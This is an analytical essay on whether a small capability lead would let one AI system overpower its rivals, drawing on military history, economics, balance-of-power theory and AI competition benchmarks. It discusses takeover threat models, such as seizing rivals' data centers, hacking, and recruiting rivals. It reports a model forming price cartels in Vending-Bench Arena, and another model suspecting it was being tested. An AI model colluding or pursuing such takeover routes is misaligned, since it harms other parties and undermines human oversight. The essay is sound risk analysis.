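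If Biddle is right, the war is a poor guide to what a small lead in AI would achieve. The coalition had a large advantage in both technology and skill. A leading AI system's closest rivals would be nearly as capable as it is, and they should make few mistakes that its technology could exploit. Leela's wins without a rook also depended on the opponent's errors. The analogy works better if the leader gets decades ahead of everyone else in technology, but that would no longer be a small lead.

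The Gulf War also wasn't a case of one leader beating many rivals, since the side with the advantage was itself a coalition.

### How large a disadvantage has quality offset?

In the Six-Day War of 1967, about 200,000 Israelis defeated 328,000 Arab soldiers, who outnumbered them 1.6 to one. Israel's combat effectiveness value (CEV) of 1.75 against Egypt would have been roughly enough to offset this disadvantage, but Israel also destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a surprise attack at the start of the war. In the Falklands, about 6,400 British troops defeated an Argentine force twice as large. The estimated British CEV was at least 2.5.

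Larger disadvantages are rarer. The Dupuy Institute's *Analysis for Force Ratios using the Campaign Data Base (CaDB)* (2024) lists one campaign in which the attacker won with 0.3 soldiers for each defender. This was Suomussalmi, where the Finns defeated a Soviet force in the winter of 1939–40. The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas were less lopsided in numbers than they may look, because the Spanish had many local allies.

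Among armies with similar weapons, better quality has commonly made up for being outnumbered 1.5 or 2 to one, and occasionally 3 to one. The highest CEV in the table is a rough estimate of 4, which would make an army equal to four rivals of its own size, not ten. AI systems might differ from one another more than human armies do, but a leader only slightly better than each rival would be more like the Germans in the west, whose CEV of 1.2 was too low to offset two opponents of equal size.

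The size of such an edge is also hard to judge before the fighting starts. Dupuy's forecast of American casualties in the Gulf War was the lowest published, according to Lawrence, and Biddle reports that even the best published forecast was at least three times too high and most were more than ten times too high. Rivals could underestimate a leading AI system just as badly, or the leader could overestimate itself and attack a coalition it was too weak to beat.

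## Does a little more intelligence bring much more power outside games?

In a game, better thinking wins by producing better moves. Outside games, turning intelligence into power takes two steps. Intelligence has to make someone better at a task, such as designing a weapon or winning an argument, and success at that task has to bring money, territory or influence. Magnus Carlsen would beat almost anyone at chess, but his skill gives him hardly any power away from the board. People who expect a small lead in AI to matter a great deal usually stress the first step, while people who doubt it tend to stress the second.

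### The case for steep returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts with evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. If every gain in intelligence required a tenfold increase in hardware, a fourfold increase couldn't have made us human. The pace of evolution doesn't suggest diminishing returns either, since by his rough estimate the last big step toward modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the one before it.

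Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which in humans is about a fifth of the body's total. Whenever a mutation made brains more efficient, they could have shrunk and kept the same ability while using less energy. They grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used. He admits this shows that the returns were significant but not how large they were.

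He adds that any sound theory has to explain why ten chimpanzees can't replace one human. He would therefore use extra computing power to make minds larger, faster or better designed before using it to make more of them. If he is right, a coalition can't easily make up for its members' lower ability by adding more members.

The main objection is that humans may have made a gain that nobody can repeat. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, and language lets each generation build on what the last one learned. Yudkowsky suggests that a thousand individuals who pass on 1 percent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, but that a thousand who pass on everything might not outdo a hundred million who pass on 1 percent. Humans already share knowledge, so sharing it perfectly could add much less than starting to share it did.

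Yudkowsky accepts that humans crossed some thresholds of this kind, but doubts that such a young species has crossed them all. People still can't copy a skill from one brain to another, rewrite their own brains or expand onto new hardware.

This is a reasonable case that a much more intelligent system would be much more powerful. It is weaker evidence about a small lead, because the gap between humans and chimpanzees is enormous and took millions of years to evolve, and being slightly cleverer doesn't let one chimpanzee rule the others.

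A small lead could still become a large one. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at 3 percent, because China could easily adopt what others had already discovered. But the genes for the better brains that evolved in our ancestors never reached the chimpanzees, so that gap kept widening.

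AI could follow either pattern. If developers sell or publish their improvements, small leads should stay small. If the leading project keeps its discoveries secret and quickly uses them to make more, Yudkowsky thinks a rival only seven days behind could end up helpless. He considers the second outcome more likely, mainly because he expects large returns, which is the point in dispute.

### How superstar markets magnify small differences

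In some markets, the best performer earns far more than the second best, even if the difference in quality is slight. The economist Sherwin Rosen attributed this to two conditions in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Customers must regard lesser talent as a poor substitute, so that several mediocre performances don't make up for one excellent one. A single performer must also be able to serve a very large audience at little extra cost.

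Suppose a million people agree that one singer is slightly better than another. If both only sing in halls with 2,000 seats, the better one sells out and nearly all of the million have to listen to someone else. Once they can make recordings, the better singer can supply all million listeners and far outsell the other, even though the difference in talent is as small as before.

AI systems fit this model fairly well, since a developer can run many copies of the best one, though serving more customers still takes more compute. Rivals also limit what the leader can charge. If the second singer gives recordings away, the better one can charge only what listeners think the small difference is worth. A leading AI company could likewise win most of the customers and still make little profit from its lead.

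The model also describes customers who choose freely. A top singer can't stop listeners from preferring someone else next year, but an AI system that gained control of its rivals' computers could stop those rivals from ever competing again.

### The case for shallow returns

Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains much of human power. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American is more powerful because of what other people have discovered and built. Someone exceptionally clever also adds only a little to a large project. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

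So we shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. By default, it would get a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone else can buy, and only if people paid it, listened to it and let it own things. Grace makes an exception for a system that operates on the scale of a society. That exception is important because a leading system with enough computers to run a million copies of itself might operate on that scale.

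In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead someone has to plan. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models easily beat simple ones for the next few days, but none can do much better than the seasonal average a few weeks ahead.

When small errors grow exponentially, even a large improvement in the starting data extends a forecast only modestly. If errors double every two days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by two days, and reducing it a thousandfold extends the forecast by only about twenty days.

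Barak and Edelman imagine a firm run entirely by AI systems competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage, because a chief executive makes long-term plans, and the world is too unpredictable for elaborate ones.

They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. If leadership mainly required processing information well, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

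These scores are weak evidence because they show who gets a job, not how much more a leader would achieve with greater intelligence. Within one occupation, the pattern is even reversed. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 above the mean, while heads of large companies scored more than twice as far above it.

The forecasting argument is stronger, but it applies to plans that take years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which takes much less time. A leader that could win by hacking in a week would not need to forecast the next decade. Even in a long conflict, it could revise its plans every day and gain a little each time. Barak and Edelman answer that defenders will have AI too and could use it to write provably secure software. How well that would work depends on how good the defenders' systems are.

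Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than any lack of capability. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, reports their example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), describes AI as a technology that, like electricity and the internet, can transform the world without being a new species that takes it over.

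If they are right, a company with a slightly better AI system won't quickly outgrow the rest of the economy through lawful trade, because its customers, suppliers and regulators will take time to adapt. The same delays could make it easier to seize power by force, because they slow the defenders. A hospital may need weeks of testing and approval before it installs a security update, while an AI system breaking into its network doesn't have to wait for approval.

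### What people can tell us about more capable systems

Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are a little more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

Grace uses chess to answer the objection that people are too similar for the differences between them to matter much. By rough estimates, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best human players from the worst, so the best would be favored 100,000 to 1 in a game without draws. The gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random may be from 400 to 2,800 points. Humans therefore cover a large part of the scale, at least in chess.

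These facts show that large differences in ability often lead to modest differences in income under ordinary laws and in ordinary jobs, but not what those differences would do in a conflict without courts or police. A clever person also has only one body and a limited working life and can't be copied, whereas every copy of an AI system has the same advantages as the original.

An AI system might also be able to keep reinvesting its gains. If a leader started with the same resources as each of its rivals, and a slight edge let it increase them by 1 percent more per week, it would have about 1.7 times as much as each rival after a year and 177 times as much after ten years. This assumes that nobody copies its methods or stops it, and that opportunities don't run out, so real growth would probably be much slower. But we can learn almost nothing from salary data about whether such an edge exists.

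They also don't show whether returns rise or fall at higher levels of ability. Chess has examples of both. An extra knight is worth more to masters than to beginners, but near perfect play, even a clear advantage in skill produces mostly draws. The comparison with chimpanzees involves a huge gap at a lower level of intelligence, and the IQ data come from people who live under the same laws. To estimate how much a small lead would help one superhuman system against another, we have to look at how the particular activity rewards ability.

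### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues provide a way to do this by comparing a developer that spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending keeps growing. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so even the developer with fixed spending improves its systems. The researchers ask whether it eventually catches up.

Let P(C) be performance with C units of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in chips and methods. Both developers start with C₀. Each year, the first multiplies its effective compute by a, and the second by a larger number, b. A measure is "meek" if, for every such pair of growth rates, the gap between them eventually vanishes:

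P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as the number of years, t, increases

If the gap doesn't vanish, the measure is "mighty". These definitions apply to measures that change smoothly with compute and never fall as it increases.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A score out of 100 is an example. For measures without a limit, and with a technical condition that rules out erratic growth, they prove that a measure is meek only if

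P(C) / log(log C) → 0 as C increases

The gap between the two developers closes only on a measure that grows more slowly than the double logarithm of their compute. After many years, the logarithms of their compute are close to t·log b and t·log a. One is a fixed multiple of the other, so taking logarithms again leaves a constant gap of log(log b / log a).

Very few useful measures grow that slowly. With logarithms to base 10, increasing compute from 10¹⁰ units to 10¹⁰⁰ raises log(log C) only from 1 to 2. Elo ratings in games such as Hex grow with the logarithm of compute, which is much faster, so these ratings are mighty as long as that trend continues.

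The same AI systems can look weak or powerful depending on what we measure. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an AI system's work every few hours and wants as few failures as possible between checks. The other wants to give the system the longest task it can complete fairly reliably. The first engineer will eventually find a cheap system almost as good as an expensive one, but the second will always do better with the expensive one.

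They estimate that chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year and methods by 2.8, while the leading developers triple their spending. At these rates, the developer with a fixed budget follows the leader's path at about 55 percent of the speed. The table combines this with METR's older estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete half the time doubles every seven months. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. Both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023.

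| Years from start | Task length, growing budget | Task length, fixed budget | Success on four-hour tasks, growing budget | Success on four-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 68 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The gap in success on four-hour tasks grows to 46 percentage points by the fifth year, then shrinks to 8 by the tenth. Between the fifth and tenth years, the leader's advantage in task length grows from about 14-fold to 210-fold. A follower can therefore fall far behind the leader before eventually catching up.

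A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. If a task fails whenever any step fails, a system that errs on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent halves the error rate and doubles that length to about 138 steps.

### Contests that reward rank

Some prizes go only to the best performer. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract for whichever model scores highest. Such contests fall outside their framework because the result depends on several competitors' abilities, and a tiny improvement can move one of them from second place to first. Even if two models both approached a perfect score, the leader could still win every contract with an advantage too small to matter for any other purpose.

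When luck also affects the result, they suggest using win rates or Elo ratings. Suppose strength is proportional to effective compute, as in the random-number model, and from an equal start one developer triples its spending each year while another's stays fixed. The first developer's system would beat the other's 75 percent of the time after one year, 90 percent after two and 96 percent after three. This growing gap would soon be hard to see in the systems' results against a fixed, older opponent.

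A leading AI system's nearest rivals would probably not have fixed budgets, though. If the leader always had twice a rival's effective compute, the same model would give it a two-thirds chance of winning, however capable both became.

### Which measure fits conflict, persuasion, research and defense?

In research, whether a system can solve a given problem is a bounded measure. Rivals will solve it later, so the leader's advantage depends on how much it can do with the solution before they catch up. Yudkowsky thought that if a system could predict protein structures by reasoning alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AI systems can now predict most protein structures well, but the kind of nanotechnology he had in mind hasn't followed. Designing molecular machines is harder than predicting the shapes of natural proteins, so this doesn't refute his general view, but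 it suggests that a brilliant solution may bring less power than people expect.

The number of people limits how many anyone can persuade, and the real limit may be much lower. Barak and Edelman point out that our superior intelligence hardly helps us talk a dog into giving up a bone. Grace adds that people may learn to resist better advertising. But when two campaigns compete for the same voters, only their rank matters, because 51 percent of the vote wins the whole office. A small advantage in persuasion might therefore change who governs, even if neither campaign could change many minds.

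The outcome of a conflict also depends mostly on relative ability, but attackers and defenders may need different skills. Fogelson and colleagues note that one model may be slightly better at finding security flaws and another at repairing them, so a single measure of capability won't predict who wins.

A defensive score close to 100 percent can be misleading. Suppose a country's software contains 10,000 security flaws. The defenders' AI systems find and fix 99 percent of them, while the leader can find 99.9 percent, including all those that the defenders found. The leader is ahead by less than one percentage point but knows of 90 unfixed flaws, and it may need only one. If the defenders later reach 99.9 percent and the leader 99.99, it still knows of nine. Because the leader's advantage shrinks as both sides improve, the defenders will eventually be safe from this threat, but they might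 lose long before then.

When a danger depends on a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, trailing systems will reach that level too. The leader then has no lasting advantage, but many more people and AI systems can do serious harm. According to Fogelson and colleagues, whether this spread makes the world safer depends on the threat. Each additional capable system adds to the risk if a single badly behaved one is enough to cause a catastrophe, but having more systems may protect everyone if the defensive efforts of many well-behaved ones add up.

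## What happens when AI models of unequal ability compete?

Language models now compete with one another in business, price negotiations, games and hacking contests. In some of these contests a model faces several rivals, and the models differ in ability, as a leader and its rivals would. Most of the contests involve few trials, so they reveal a large capability margin more reliably than a small one.

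### Running competing businesses

In the most realistic contest so far, which began on November 30, 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launch five businesses with $1,000 of real money per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money in that time. Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing, so a model that spent nothing would have beaten it. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business called Same Day Funeral Programs that made two sales and lost $503. Such a short contest rewards caution, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best at business.

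Andon Labs' simulations last longer. In Vending-Bench 2, a model gets $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. TechFeed explains that they can email, trade with and pay each other, and that they know their rivals are AI systems but not which ones. The table compares average final balances in the two versions, combining TechFeed's figures for the July Arena with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

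| Arena round | Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |

GPT-6 Sol's large lead carried over into the Arena. It made 37 percent more than the next best model when each worked alone and 30 percent more when they competed. The smaller leads didn't carry over. Working alone, Opus 5 made 16 percent more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made slightly less in the Arena, and Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also switched order. Luck could explain both reversals, since Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a spread of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, but competition clearly didn't turn these small leads into large ones.

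GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games. If its two rivals were equally strong, that record would imply that it was six times as strong as each of them, a lead of about 310 Elo points. But four games are far too few to rely on. Even if all three models had been equally good, there would have been a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three games.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made 8 percent more than GPT-6 Sol when each worked alone, but a simulated year cost $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol. For the price of running one Astra, its rivals could run almost eight copies of Sol.

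General ability didn't reliably predict earnings. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Yet *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, a test of running a vending machine business. The model recognized that it was being tested and suspected that customers' complaints and suppliers' bankruptcies were traps. It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

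A model's willingness to cheat can matter too. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and made less money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier model also behaved better and earned less. Honesty doesn't always hurt performance, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score in September. But a system that follows the rules could lose to a slightly less capable one that cheats.

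These rankings go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Sol made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come first in the Arena two months earlier.

### Bargaining with a weaker model

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer that knew how strong demand would be and a seller that didn't had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu measured how the two sides divided the resulting profit.

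Buyers and sellers have different advantages, so the table averages each pair's results over both roles. The last column treats the profit share as a chess score.

| Better bargainer | Opponent | Share of the profit | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 58.9% | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 58.6% | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 55.7% | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 53.7% | 25 |

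GPT-5-mini is a smaller, weaker model from the same family as GPT-5.2, while the other three models were their developers' best in the study. All the gaps are modest, and the three between the top models almost add up, as Elo ratings require. But a share of the profit can't be read as a chance of winning, because a model that took 56 percent of the profit in every deal would win every time if the larger share counted as a win.

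Gemini did best as both buyer and seller, but the order of Qwen and GPT-5.2 depended on the role. Against the other top models, Qwen took about 60 percent of the profit as a buyer and GPT-5.2 took 55 percent. As a seller, Qwen kept only 27 percent, while GPT-5.2 kept 43 percent. Gemini tended to claim 82 to 92 percent of the profit in its first offer, whereas Qwen as a seller usually just added a margin to its costs.

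Larger differences in ability showed up in how often models blundered. In 19.2 percent of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6 percent of negotiations between middling models, and never when one of the best models bargained with a copy of itself. If a contest ended as soon as one side made such a mistake and the other didn't, a middling model would be favored over a weak one by almost 40 to 1, a lead of around 640 Elo points. This measure is of little use for comparing the best models, because only three of their 1,440 negotiations with each other ended in such a contract, all with Qwen as the seller.

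The circumstances of the negotiation mattered more than the models. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose with every round of delay. When the buyer lost little by waiting and the seller lost a lot, the buyer got about 67 percent of the profit. When the positions were reversed, it got 26 percent. This difference of about 40 percentage points compares with a change of about 17 when two GPT models swapped the roles of buyer and seller. A stronger model that needs a quick deal might therefore get worse terms than a weaker one that can wait.

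Anthropic ran a smaller experiment with real goods in December 2025. Copies of its model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who couldn't intervene. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes four parallel runs of this market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

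For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so Opus's advantage was 12 or 13 percent of the price in each role. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Haiku still made plenty of reasonable trades, even though it was much less capable than Opus.

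People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a perfectly fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split is equivalent to a lead of about 76 Elo points, though chance could easily have produced it. If the owners of weaker systems don't notice that they are losing, they have little reason to join forces against the leader.

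An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), also found that larger models negotiated better prices as both buyers and sellers. The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompts affect how well agents negotiate. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the price or the chance of a sale. But Liang and Xu cite a competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that carried out 182,812 negotiations, and the organizers identified prompting strategy as a central influence on the results. Competitors who try many instructions probably find better ones than employees who just ask an agent to bargain hard.

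### A battle royale, Werewolf, poker and chess

A battle royale is a game in which the last player standing wins. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Jacky Liang, 2026) reports 30 such games between eleven language models. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43 percent of them, and three models never won. Equally able models would each have won about 9 percent on average.

Grok's record implies that it was about 7.6 times as strong as an average rival, a lead of about 350 Elo points. With only 30 games, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 490 points. The same calculation would apply to one player against ten rivals whose strengths add in full. But these ten also fought each other, so Grok would probably have won less often against a coalition.

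The successful model's wins didn't come from having the greatest general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept telling other players where it was and asking them to team up, which is a poor way to survive this kind of game. The cheapest model cost one twenty-seventh as much per win as the most expensive one.

Google's data-science platform, Kaggle, runs Game Arena with Google DeepMind to test AI models in several games. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in both chess and Werewolf in early 2026. In Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who discuss whom to suspect and vote to remove someone. The Gemini models were good at noticing when a player's votes contradicted its public claims and at persuading their teammates.

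Gemini 3 Pro led in chess, Werewolf and Liang and Xu's bargaining task, which are very different from one another. This is some evidence that general ability carries over from one contest to another, although the bargaining study didn't include models from every major developer.

Google added poker to test how models handle risk. Poker needs far more trials than chess because luck affects each hand so much. Suppose one model gains an average of 0.1 chips per hand, while luck typically moves the result by 10 chips either way. It would need about 16,000 hands to have a 90 percent chance of being ahead.

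When Game Arena began in 2025, Google planned more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Chessdom reports that the first chess ranking used at least 40 games per pair. If two equal models play 40 games without draws, luck typically creates an apparent gap of about 55 Elo points. Playing a hundred games reduces this to about 35 points, which is still enough to hide a small lead.

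In this first chess contest, eight models played from written descriptions of the game, without tools or any check that their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won an accompanying knockout exhibition. A model can win just by remembering where the pieces are when its opponent loses track of them, so results like these may depend more on avoiding basic mistakes than on planning well.

### Attack and defense

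In some security contests, one AI agent attacks a system and another defends it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) covers a competition in which 22 attacking and 21 defending agents fought more than 18,000 battles on two days in April 2026.

A smaller test in the same study matched an attacker running on Claude Opus with defenders running on different models, in five scenarios. With one set of prompts, each defender fought 15 battles per scenario. Of the Gemini and Opus defenders, one did better in four scenarios, by 4 to 12 battles, and the other did better in the fifth, by 10 battles, which is equivalent to a gap of about 570 Elo points. Because the better defender depended on the scenario, no single rating could describe how well either model defends.

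Having different weaknesses can help a group of defenders if the attacker has to defeat all of them in the same way, since one of them may well hold out. But if the attacker needs to break into only one system, different weaknesses give it more ways in, because it can choose the method that works best against each defender.

The prompt also affected the results. In one scenario, changing it eliminated a gap of 10 battles out of 15 between the Gemini and Opus defenders. Someone who saw only the first results might have attributed the whole gap to the models.

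*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) ran 20-minute matches in which both sides attacked and defended at once. A cybersecurity model called alias1 played against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines, which are too few to reveal a small lead in ability.

AI agents may also have to supervise more capable ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that a weaker overseer's chance of success falls as the rating gap grows, and that the rate of decline varies widely by task.

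*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, says that an agent's memory, its rules for using tools, and how it divides up work, including among several agents, can matter as much as its model. Rivals with a slightly weaker model could therefore make up for a leader's advantage by improving these other parts of their agents. The leader could copy the improvements, but until it did, its higher score on a general test might not help it win.

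## Do weaker rivals combine against a leader?

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they will combine to stop it. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known modern defender, wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*).

States can resist a leader in two ways, according to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). They can form an alliance, or each can build up its own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions. AI developers could likewise act together against a dangerous system, or each could copy the leader's methods to narrow the capability margin.

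The theory doesn't predict that every state will oppose the leader. The leader's neighbors should resist first, because they are the most likely victims and can defend their own territory with little effort. Distant states can leave the work to the neighbors, and very weak states may hide or join the leader, since their help would hardly change the result.

The margin the leader needs depends heavily on how many rivals join together. Ten rivals that fully pool their strength offset a lead of 400 Elo points, but three offset only 191. If only one resists, any lead makes the leader the favorite.

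### Why each rival may prefer to wait

Suppose a leader is twice as strong as each of three rivals, a lead of 120 Elo points, and the rivals' strengths add in full. If k of them fight, they win with probability k / (k + 2), which is 33 percent for one rival, 50 percent for two and 60 percent for three. Every rival, whether it fought or not, keeps its independence, worth 100 units, if they win and loses it if they don't. Each rival that fights also loses 20 units, win or lose.

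| Other rivals who fight | Expected value of waiting | Expected value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 |
| One | 33 | 30 |
| Two | 50 | 40 |

If all three fight, they will probably win, and each can expect 40 units. But a rival that expects the other two to fight does better by staying out, because joining them would raise their chance of winning by only 10 percentage points and it would lose 20 units by fighting. Once it has dropped out, one of the remaining two has a reason to do the same. The last rival would rather fight than surrender, but it has only a one-in-three chance of winning. It can expect 13 units and the others 33, so all three are worse off than if they had fought together.

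Economists call this free riding. Here, a fine of more than 10 units for staying out or a cost of fighting below 10 would solve the problem. Free riding is also less tempting when the coalition needs every member. If the three rivals were certain to win together and certain to lose if anyone stayed out, each would want to fight, provided it trusted the others to fight too.

In 1805, Prussia had to choose whether to join Austria and Russia in their war against Napoleon. It stayed out, and Napoleon defeated the other two at Austerlitz. Prussia went to war with him the next year and lost most of its army within weeks. By waiting, it had let Napoleon fight his enemies separately, which is an advantage under Lanchester's square law.

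A rival can also change sides. If one of the three rivals in the example joins the leader, the coalition's chance falls from 60 percent to 40, compared with 50 if that rival stays out. Schweller's title refers to states that join the stronger side for a share of the gains. The leader can encourage this by offering each rival a separate deal, and it needs only one of them to accept. But a rival that accepts must trust the leader to keep its word after the others are gone.

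Rivals may also fear each other more than they fear the leader. Kaufman and colleagues point out that a state can sensibly side with a strong but distant power against a neighbor slightly weaker than that power, and so help the distant power become dominant. Similarly, the developer of the third-best AI system may care more about overtaking the second-best than about restraining the best.

### How often have coalitions failed?

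Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe, where no state ever conquered all the others for long. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases from other times and places, including the Middle East under Assyria, ancient India, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, China's Warring States and early modern East Asia.

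The usual outcome in these cases was hegemony, in which one state controlled the foreign policy of others. The researchers classed a system as dominated if one state controlled most of it, so Rome counts even though it never conquered the Parthian Empire on its eastern border. In China, the state of Qin went further, conquering all six of its main rivals by 221 BCE.

Free riding and separate deals only partly explain why weaker states can fail to stop a leader. Reforms that would make a state stronger usually hurt powerful people inside it, who then try to block them. States may also be unsure which power is the real threat until it is too late.

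Kaufman and colleagues add that a leader can achieve dominance more easily when it can quickly turn what it conquers into more strength. Ancient empires had to govern and tax the lands they conquered, and the people there often rebelled. An AI system that seized a rival's data center might be able to run copies of itself there the same day, although the owner could cut off the power.

Some scholars reply that balance-of-power theory was meant to cover only some groups of states. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that it holds for Europe and perhaps for some other systems of neighboring land powers, but not for the global system of sea powers. Over the last five centuries, European states often formed alliances against a dominant land power. At sea, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions, and states allied with the leading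 sea power more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers mostly want access to markets, while a dominant land power wants its neighbors' territory. If they are right, an AI system that earns money by selling useful services might meet little resistance as it grows, even if it or its owner later adopts different goals.

Even in Europe, coalitions formed late. Levy and Thompson (2007) report that the great powers systematically opposed land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not weaker leading powers. Waiting worked because a land power close to dominance still needed years of war to achieve it. A small lead in AI might attract no coalition at all, which would be dangerous if a small lead were enough to prevail.

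The European record also doesn't show that coalitions reliably stop a leader. Historians often list five failed attempts to dominate the continent, by the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in each world war. If a coalition had an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt, it would stop all five about a third of the time. With the same odds, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The same tendency to combine could therefore produce centuries of balance in one region and an empire in another.

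Russia and later the United States also entered the European system from outside and joined the coalitions. New AI systems might do the same if developers keep releasing them, but a leader that controlled most of the world's computers could prevent that.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarizes a review of four books on the subject. The review concludes that the evidence contradicts the strong versions of the theory. A weak version, in which states feel pressure to resist a leader but don't necessarily succeed, might fit the evidence.

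### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some leaders have won by recruiting the rivals who might have stopped them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave three examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post for AI Impacts. He was responding to the idea that an AI system would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over, which is close to Hanson's standard.

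Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized key ports around the Indian Ocean in the early 1510s, usually with about a thousand European soldiers against much larger forces.

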